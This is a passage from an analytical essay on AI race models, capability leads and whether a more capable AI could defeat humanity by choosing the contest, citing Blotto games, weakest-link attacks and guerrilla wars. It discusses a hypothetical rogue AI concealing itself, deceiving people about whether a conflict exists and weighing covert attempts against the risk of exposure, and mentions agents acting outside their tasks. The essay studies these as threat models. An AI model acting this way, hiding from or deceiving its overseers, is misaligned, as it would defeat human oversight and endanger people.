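| 0.1 | 0.1 | 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8–4.3 | none | above 4.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 62% | below 1.2 | 1.2–1.4 | none | above 1.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 88% | below 1.4 | none | 1.4–3.6 | above 3.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 73% | below 0.7 | none | 0.7–1.6 | above 1.6 |

More uncertainty makes a mutual pause easier to sustain, because cutting corners then changes the odds less. A smaller prize also helps. In the first row, reducing W from 1 to 0.7 lowers one threshold from 2.8 to 1.7 and the other from 4.3 to 2.7.

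The preprint's thresholds suggest that the temptation to race is stronger when one state is slightly behind than when the two are level, although the preprint describes it as greatest at parity. At σ = 0.1, a mutual pause can be stable once C exceeds 1.6 at exact parity, but C has to exceed 2.8 with a gap of 0.1. A laggard gains slightly more from racing alone, since its chance of winning rises from 27 to 62 per cent, compared with 50 to 82 per cent at parity. It is also less likely to win with an unsafe system and so cause the catastrophe.

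On the steepest curve, where there is almost no uncertainty, a small lead guarantees victory only if both states make the same choice. Racing alone shifts the lead by 0.15 in a state's favor, so a front-runner that pauses with a lead of 0.1 is certain to lose to a laggard that races.

### An earlier model without luck

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race without luck. (This is Stuart Armstrong, not the Armstrong of the salvo models.) Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that the AI works as intended instead of causing a disaster.

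If every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team always wins, whether its lead is 0.01 or 1. A larger lead lets it be more careful and still win. Its safety level, the probability that it avoids a disaster, equals its lead divided by the teams' enmity, up to a maximum of 1. An enmity of 1 means that a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. At that level of enmity, a winner with a lead of 0.1 causes a disaster nine times in ten, and it would need a lead of 1 to be completely safe.

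Leopold Aschenbrenner made a related case for racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* recounts that he wanted the United States to build a healthy lead and then "cash in" part of it for extra work on alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend. The 2013 model supports him in one respect, since a leader with a longer lead takes more safety precautions. But it also implies that a leader only slightly ahead of a hated rival will take almost no precautions.

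Knowing more about capabilities tends to make the race more dangerous. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, the risk of disaster is zero if no team knows any capability, including its own, because both choose full safety. The risk is 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 per cent if each knows every team's. With five teams, the three risks are 60, 67 and 67 per cent.

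Armstrong and colleagues give a disaster a value of 0, the same as losing to a rival when enmity is 1. In the 2026 preprint, a disaster can be far worse than losing, and the only choices are to race or pause. These two changes produce the preprint's trust and subversion outcomes.

### Building it first and winning a war

Both models stop when somebody builds the system. The user has to specify what the winner can then do to its rivals, through the input W or enmity. The chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage can therefore be lower than the chance of winning the race. If both states race, the front-runner in the first row of the table has a 73 per cent chance of winning, but a 62 per cent chance of building a system it can control (0.73 × 0.85). If such a system could overcome a nuclear-armed rival half the time, the front-runner would have a 31 per cent chance of dominating that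 rival.

Under Katzke and Futerman's two conditions, the remaining step must bring a sudden leap in military capability and the ability to undermine nuclear deterrents. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would meet both. If the gain came gradually, other states could keep up with their own projects, or see the advantage coming and interfere.

A state undermines a nuclear power's deterrent only if that power can no longer credibly threaten retaliation, which is a much stricter requirement than being likely to win a war. Katzke and Futerman suggest that the United States might ultimately prevail in an all-out war with China, but say it is unwilling to risk losing a major city. On that reasoning, raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 does little to weaken deterrence as long as some warheads would still get through.

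Suppose the defender has 400 warheads and the attacker wants a 90 per cent chance that none reaches a target. If each warhead's fate is independent of the others, the attacker needs about a 99.97 per cent chance of stopping each one, or about one failure in 3,800. Independence may be the wrong assumption for a cyberattack on the command system, which could disable every weapon at once or none at all. The attacker's chance of success would then be the chance that the cyberattack works, and the attacker could not safely test it beforehand.

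*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) considers methods like those on Pimpale's list, such as finding the submarines. It also reports James Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Fearon questions whether anyone can usefully define something that is by hypothesis beyond our conception. The paper replies that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, and compares humans speculating about it to gorillas wondering how people might defeat them. That is a fair reason not to dismiss the possibility, but it doesn't help us estimate its probability.

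Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give more specific reasons for doubt. One comes from Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and think a lead in AI is rather unlikely to turn quickly into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons such as drones, and slow progress in robotics would delay their manufacture. Another reason is that catching up costs less than leading, because a follower can train its own model on the outputs of the leader's model.

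A follower can also steal the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, where only the top level protects against a determined and well-resourced state. Even a very fast series of improvements might not secure the lead, because a state that loses control of its own AI has no strategic advantage. They concede that these arguments are not conclusive, since AI could improve cybersecurity and better algorithms could let a leader pull away.

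They show the overall effect in a payoff table by lowering the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as mutual restraint. A state therefore no longer gains by racing when its rival holds back. The payoffs only rank the outcomes, so we can't convert them into odds. These sceptical sources are also not fully independent, because Leonard Dung co-wrote this paper, the May preprint and the October paper, and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum co-wrote two of the three.

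A state that wants a decisive lead faces a further difficulty under Katzke and Futerman's conditions, because its rivals will refrain from attacking the project only if they don't understand its importance, don't know about it, or think they can win the race themselves. The last case requires a close race, in which the leader can't be sure of victory. The leap also has to be extremely rapid, and Katzke and Futerman consider the risk of losing control highest in that scenario.

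### The size of the lead in 2026

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark results into an index of model capability. The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 leads Epoch's table, which runs to early August 2026, with a score of 162.5. OpenAI's best model is less than a point behind, well within the margin of error. The strongest model with openly available weights, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out in July and scores 157.3. The 90 per cent intervals for Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 just overlap.

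We can express an open model's lag in months by finding when the frontier first reached at least the same score:

| Open model | Release | Score | First frontier model at or above it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, December 2024 | 1 month |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3, April 2025 | 7 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4 months |

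These lags depend on release dates, and companies may have stronger models that they have not released.

The top score has since jumped. Globaia, a site that charts Epoch's data, put it at 174 in November 2026, for Claude Fable 5.2. Comparing that with Kimi K3's score would exaggerate the lag, because one model is from November and the other from July. Epoch also refits the whole index as it adds models, so scores from different dates can differ by a few points. Globaia counts 12 times since March 2023 that the record passed from one company to another.

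How many months a lead in points represents depends on how fast scores are rising. Globaia reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 since, on Anthropic's own version of the index. At Epoch's rate of 14 points a year, the five points between Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 represent more than four months of progress, but at 29 points a year they represent about two. At the faster rate, a rival that stays four and a half months behind would go from five points behind to about 11. Under a difference form, that would improve the leader's odds even though the rival's delay had not changed.

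Epoch AI says an index value is an abstract number on its own, and uses logistic curves to convert it into expected scores on particular benchmarks. Those curves describe how well a model answers a set of questions, not how it would fare against another model or an army. No one appears to have published a conversion from index points, or from months of lead, into odds of victory in a conflict. A five-point lead would give its holder a 55 per cent chance of winning if each point multiplied the odds by 1.04, and an 88 per cent chance if each point multiplied them by 1.5.

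## When the stronger side can choose the contest

No measure of a lead, whether in months or index points, gives odds of victory without a definition of what the two sides are competing at. Lanchester's equations, the salvo models and the models of an AI race all fix the contest in advance. Both sides know they are opponents, and the formula defines strength and victory. A more capable opponent might instead choose the time, place and kind of contest, or act before the other side knows there is one.

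The best-known holders of this view are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its sixth chapter is titled "We'd Lose", and the book's online *Resources for Chapter 6* describes trying to counter, contain or keep up with superintelligent AIs as "a dicey affair". According to Hiscott's *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they consider it easy to predict that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it.

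On this view, we can predict the winner without knowing how it will win. titotal attributes a similar argument to Robert Miles, who compared humanity fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing a chess grandmaster. Miles thought the details of such a fight didn't matter, because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". A commenter on titotal's post went further, arguing that a superintelligence would keep people from noticing any conflict until its victory was certain.

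If that is right, the earlier curves may be accurate but irrelevant, because they describe contests the stronger side would avoid. Two simple models show how much the choice of contest can matter.

### Colonel Blotto

The mathematician Émile Borel described the first model, now called the Colonel Blotto game, in 1921. Two commanders divide their forces among several equally valuable battlefields without seeing each other's plans. Whoever sends the larger force to a battlefield is certain to win it. Brian Roberson solved the game for unequal armies in 2006, and Kovenock and Roberson restate his result in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields* (2010).

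Suppose there are n battlefields and the sides have A and B units, with A the larger. The stronger side's best plan is to send each battlefield a random number of units between 0 and 2A/n, with every number equally likely. The weaker side's chance of winning a battlefield is then proportional to the units it sends there, so each unit is worth the same wherever it goes. The weaker side can expect to win a fraction B/(2A) of the battlefields.

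The weaker side's best plan is to abandon some battlefields at random and compete on equal terms for the rest. With 100 units against 110, it abandons about 9 per cent of the battlefields and has an even chance on each of the others, so the stronger side wins 54.5 per cent of all battlefields on average. The table compares this with a version in which each side's chance of winning a battlefield equals its share of the units there.

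| Rule on each battlefield | 1.1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The larger force always wins | 54.5% | 75% | 95% |
| Raffle (m = 1) | 52% | 67% | 91% |

On any single battlefield in the first row, the side with even the smallest advantage wins. But over the whole game the curve is nearly as flat as a raffle's, because the weaker side can choose where to be outnumbered.

These percentages are expected shares of the battlefields, not chances of winning a war. If the war goes to whoever wins more than half of the battlefields, the problem is much harder. Kovenock and Roberson call it largely an open question, with exact solutions only for three battlefields and evenly matched sides.

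The ten-to-one figure in the first row applies only with more than 20 battlefields. With ten or fewer, the stronger side can send as many units to every battlefield as its rival has altogether, and it wins them all. A very weak side therefore benefits from opening new fronts. In *Asymmetric Conflicts with Endogenous Dimensionality* (Kovenock, Mauboussin and Roberson, 2010), both sides can add battlefields. The weaker side does so once the gap in resources passes a certain threshold, and the stronger side never does.

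People seem to find these strategies without solving the equations. In the laboratory tests reported in *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games* (2009), players with fewer resources left some battlefields empty, while players with more resources sent forces of varying size to every battlefield.

Secrecy matters more in this game than a modest edge in numbers. Suppose one side has 110 units, the other has 100, and they compete over ten battlefields. If the larger side sees its rival's deployment before it moves, it can slightly outnumber the rival everywhere and win all ten. If the smaller side has this advantage, its rival can do no better than put 11 units on each battlefield, and the smaller side still wins nine. It could win a majority even if it were outnumbered by 1.6 to 1. This supports the view of Yudkowsky and Soares to the extent that a more capable agent is better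 at predicting its opponent and hiding its own plans.

### When one breakthrough is enough

In the second model, an attacker needs only one success, so a defender has to stop every attempt. Kovenock and Roberson give power grids, oil pipelines and computer networks as examples of systems in which losing one component may disable the whole. They call the defender's task a weakest-link objective.

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and the attacker can make 100 independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 37 per cent. The attacker therefore has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The table shows how this chance changes if an advantage in skill multiplies the attacker's success rate per attempt.

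| Number of attempts | No advantage | 1.1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.1% | 2% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 10% | 18% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | 67% | 87% | over 99.9% |

With 100 attempts, a 10 per cent edge adds four percentage points. Going from one attempt to 100 adds 62 points, without any improvement in skill. The size of the edge is therefore a very poor guide to the odds unless the number of attempts is also known.

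The result depends on the attempts being independent. If they all rely on the same weakness, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the weakness exists, the attacker's chance of success stays at 1 per cent however often it tries.

It also treats the defender as passive. In a model by Clark and Konrad that Kovenock and Roberson summarise, both sides decide how much to spend on each target, and each target works like a raffle. Suppose there are 100 targets and the defender values the network 99 times as much as the attacker values breaking it. The defender then outspends the attacker by 99 to 1 on every target and stops 99 per cent of the attacks, but loses the network 63 per cent of the time. If the defender values the network 1,000 times as much, it spends more and loses the network only about 10 per cent of the time. Its spending is then about 9 per cent of what the network is worth to it.

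If the side that commits more resources to a target always wins it, the attacker does best to attack at most one target. With 100 targets and the same thousandfold difference in value, it attacks only one time in ten and succeeds in half of those attacks, or 5 per cent of the time overall. The defender can therefore considerably reduce the danger of a weakest-link contest, but only if it knows the contest exists and cares enough to defend all 100 targets.

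### Weaker sides choose too

A weaker side can also refuse the contest its opponent wants. Arreguin-Toft looked for this in 197 asymmetric wars between 1800 and 1998. He measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's figure, because strong states have commitments elsewhere, and kept the wars in which the ratio was still at least 5 to 1. Multiplying the two quantities makes the gap look larger than it would in a headcount, so a state with 3.2 times its rival's population and 3.2 times as many soldiers would qualify.

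The weaker side won nearly 30 per cent of these wars. Arreguin-Toft attributes this to how the two sides' strategies interact. A direct approach aims to destroy the enemy's ability to fight, as in a conventional attack or the defence of a border. An indirect approach aims to destroy the enemy's will to fight, through guerrilla warfare by the weaker side or what he calls barbarism by the stronger, such as systematic attacks on civilians. When both sides take the same approach, the stronger side's advantage applies in full. When their approaches differ, the war drags on, and the stronger side's government comes under pressure to give up.

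He could classify both sides' approaches in 170 of the wars:

| | Same approach | Different approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Number of wars | 148 | 22 |
| Won by the stronger side | 76% | 37% |
| Average length | 2.7 years | 4.9 years |

The stronger side's odds of winning were about five and a half times worse when the approaches differed. In a raffle, it would have to lose more than four fifths of its strength for its odds to fall that far.

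The second column rests on only 22 wars, of which the weaker side won 14. With so few cases, the weaker side's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between 43 and 80 per cent. Arreguin-Toft also counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side, which raises the weaker side's success rate. Some of the weaker side's victories had nothing to do with an unusual choice of contest. For example, he classed Israel as the weaker side in the Six-Day War of 1967 because he did not measure the quality of armies, and Israel won by a direct approach.

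His appendix also lists three famous guerrilla victories as wars in which both sides took the same approach: Algeria's war against France, the American war in Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. According to his theory, the stronger side should have won all three. The article contradicts itself on Vietnam, because he writes in a footnote that he classified the approaches there as different. He had to reduce each war to a single pair of strategies, though he counts four pairs in the Vietnam War and says the United States won two of them.

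He also uses the theory to explain why weaker sides have won more often over time, but it accounts for only a small part of the change. According to the appendix, stronger sides won about seven in eight of the wars that began before 1850 but only about half of those that began in 1950 or later. Over the same period, the share of wars in which the two sides used different approaches rose from 6 to 22 per cent. At the win rates in the table, that increase would have lowered the stronger side's success rate by only about 6 percentage points.

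One possible explanation is that the two sides had unequal amounts to lose. An earlier study of such wars, *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (Mack, 1975), pointed out that the insurgents could not invade the country they were fighting, so the war was limited for the outside power but total for them. American troops in Vietnam never exceeded a quarter of one per cent of the American population. As in Hirshleifer's model, a state can commit far less than it owns, and Mack argued that domestic politics made full mobilisation impossible.

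Insurgents could therefore win without defeating the enemy's army. France had held Indochina for more than sixty years with a local force of 15,000, but after 1946 almost 200,000 men were not enough. The French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 involved only 3 per cent of the French forces in Indochina, but it was decisive because it left the French government politically unable to send more. In Algeria, the French army broke the insurgents' organisation in Algiers, but its use of torture turned many people in France against the war, and France left within four years of that victory.

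Mack, citing Mao Zedong on the British victory at Omdurman, noted that local forces with inferior weapons lose when they fight a modern army on its own terms. He thought weakness was not enough, and that insurgents first have to avoid such battles by hiding among a friendly population, in a city or in difficult country.

Arreguin-Toft objected that a strong state often fights as if its survival were at stake. Britain fought the Boers because it believed its route to India depended on southern Africa, and American leaders came to see Vietnam as a test of their credibility. He accepted that strong states are politically vulnerable, but argued that this hurts them only when victory takes longer than the public expected.

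In both explanations, weaker sides can change the terms of a contest, but their ability to do so depends on features of the stronger side that an AI might not share. A machine seeking control has no voters who grow tired of casualties. Arreguin-Toft adds that guerrilla warfare presupposes some moral restraint by the attacker, because guerrillas leave their homes and families in the enemy's hands. If the attacker is willing to destroy the population, he expects the stronger side to win. He cites Russia's conquest of the Caucasus, where the army felled most of Chechnya's forests to deprive the fighters of cover. The record of guerrilla wars is therefore encouraging mainly for people whose opponent is constrained by public opinion or moral restraint.

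### Leaving the board

The same disagreement appears in the replies to titotal, who beat a superhuman chess engine that started without its queen. titotal concluded that superior intelligence does not guarantee victory, because some disadvantages in resources are too large to overcome. If people discovered a rogue AI early, they might have all the world's armies on their side, while the AI would still depend on people for electricity and computers. titotal doubted that it could outthink "a missile headed for your server farm at 800 km/h".

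Critics answer that a general agent, unlike Stockfish, could alter the rules, deceive its opponent about whether a game is in progress or persuade a spectator to help. One reader reversed the missile example and imagined the AI launching it before people had time to think. Another objected to the words "discovered early", because detecting deceit is itself a contest of intelligence and the AI would have no reason to reveal itself while it was weak.

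This criticism is valid because chess gives both players full information, equal numbers of moves and a fixed set of legal actions. The experiment can therefore show how much material offsets skill only under those conditions. titotal granted that secret information, new technology and betrayal all favour the more intelligent side. An AI might look for options beyond those it was given, and developers have already reported AI agents acting outside the task they were set.

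But people can also act outside the rules. An amateur who is losing to Stockfish can switch off the computer. Loosening the rules gives both sides new options, and the more intelligent side benefits only if it uses them better or can stop its opponent from using theirs. The reader who said that an AI would keep quiet also mentioned strategy games in which skilled people beat the computer even when it gets extra resources at high difficulty. That example shows that skill can overcome a material disadvantage, which titotal never denied, but those games have fixed rules.

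The claim that people would never find out also assumes a lot. Earlier versions of an AI that can hide perfectly will probably have been worse at hiding. If the ability improves gradually, people may catch clumsy attempts and prepare for better ones, but if it appears suddenly, they may get no warning. Which of these happens depends on how AI develops, and we can't learn that from a chess game.

### What limits the choice

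Choosing the contest takes resources. Arreguin-Toft gives two reasons why even great powers cannot simply adopt the ideal strategy. An army's equipment and training suit it for one kind of war, and its organisation may resist switching to another. States also prepare for the enemy they fear most. The United States built its forces for a land battle in Europe and then sent them to the jungles of Vietnam. North Vietnam had both a regular army and a guerrilla force, so it could switch between the two more easily. An AI that runs on general-purpose computers might switch faster than either country, but it would still have to wait for any factories, laboratories or vehicles its plan needed.

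Plans that take time are harder to keep secret. If a plan has 100 steps and each carries an independent 1 per cent risk that somebody notices, the plan stays secret only 37 per cent of the time. An attacker who must hide every step faces the same weakest-link problem as a defender who must protect every target.

Suppose an attacker can keep trying until it succeeds or gets caught. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and a 1 per cent chance of exposure, the attacker succeeds about half the time. If the risk of exposure is 10 per cent, it succeeds about 9 per cent of the time, and if the risk is 0.1 per cent, about 91 per cent. The attacker's odds are roughly the chance of success per attempt divided by the chance of exposure per attempt. This is the same raffle as when two fleets search for each other, so a 10 per cent edge again adds little. Many attempts therefore make a breakthrough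 likely only when failed attempts use few resources and go unnoticed.

The calculation assumes that exposure ends the contest. If the opponent cannot stop what it has discovered, secrecy no longer matters. If the opponent learns from each failure, later attempts become less likely to succeed. North Vietnam learned in this way, moving more of its resources into the guerrilla war after American firepower had destroyed its regular units in open battle. The Americans then adapted by targeting the guerrillas' leaders.

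### Testing the objection

We can predict that Stockfish will beat an amateur at chess without knowing how it will win, because we have the results of a very large number of games. We have no comparable record of open-ended contests between people and a far more capable agent, so the prediction that such an agent would win has to rest on an argument about what capability is.

Some critics of the book accept that argument. In *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's reviewer wishes that Yudkowsky and Soares had defended some of their other assumptions better, but agrees that a superintelligence could probably kill us. The review describes an AI that is smarter than any human who has ever lived, can do anything that any human has done and can carry out long-term plans. Such an AI would win almost by definition. The description is of little use for estimating the odds of an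 AI that is only somewhat better than its opponents, or of a laboratory whose system is six months ahead of another's.

Defenders of the objection can also use it to excuse any result. If an AI fails to overcome people, they can say it was not capable enough, and if it succeeds, they can say they predicted it. Lawfare notes that much has changed in AI since 2022 while Yudkowsky's pessimism has remained stable. This does not show that he is wrong, since his prediction is about systems nobody has built yet. But a forecaster should name some observation that would lower their confidence, and the choice-of-contest argument does not supply one by itself.

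Researchers could test this objection by having two AI agents of different ability compete many times with equal resources, varying only how much freedom the rules allow. If the objection is right, the better agent should win more often as the number of permitted actions grows, so m in the ratio form should rise. If the weaker agent benefits just as much from the extra freedom, m should stay flat or fall, as it does when a weak commander in Colonel Blotto can open new fronts. Researchers could repeat the experiment with wider gaps in ability to see whether the effect grows.

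Researchers would have to run such experiments in closed environments, with agents they were confident they could stop. The experiments could show how the value of choosing the contest changes over modest capability gaps, but nobody could safely run them at the gap that most worries Yudkowsky and Soares.
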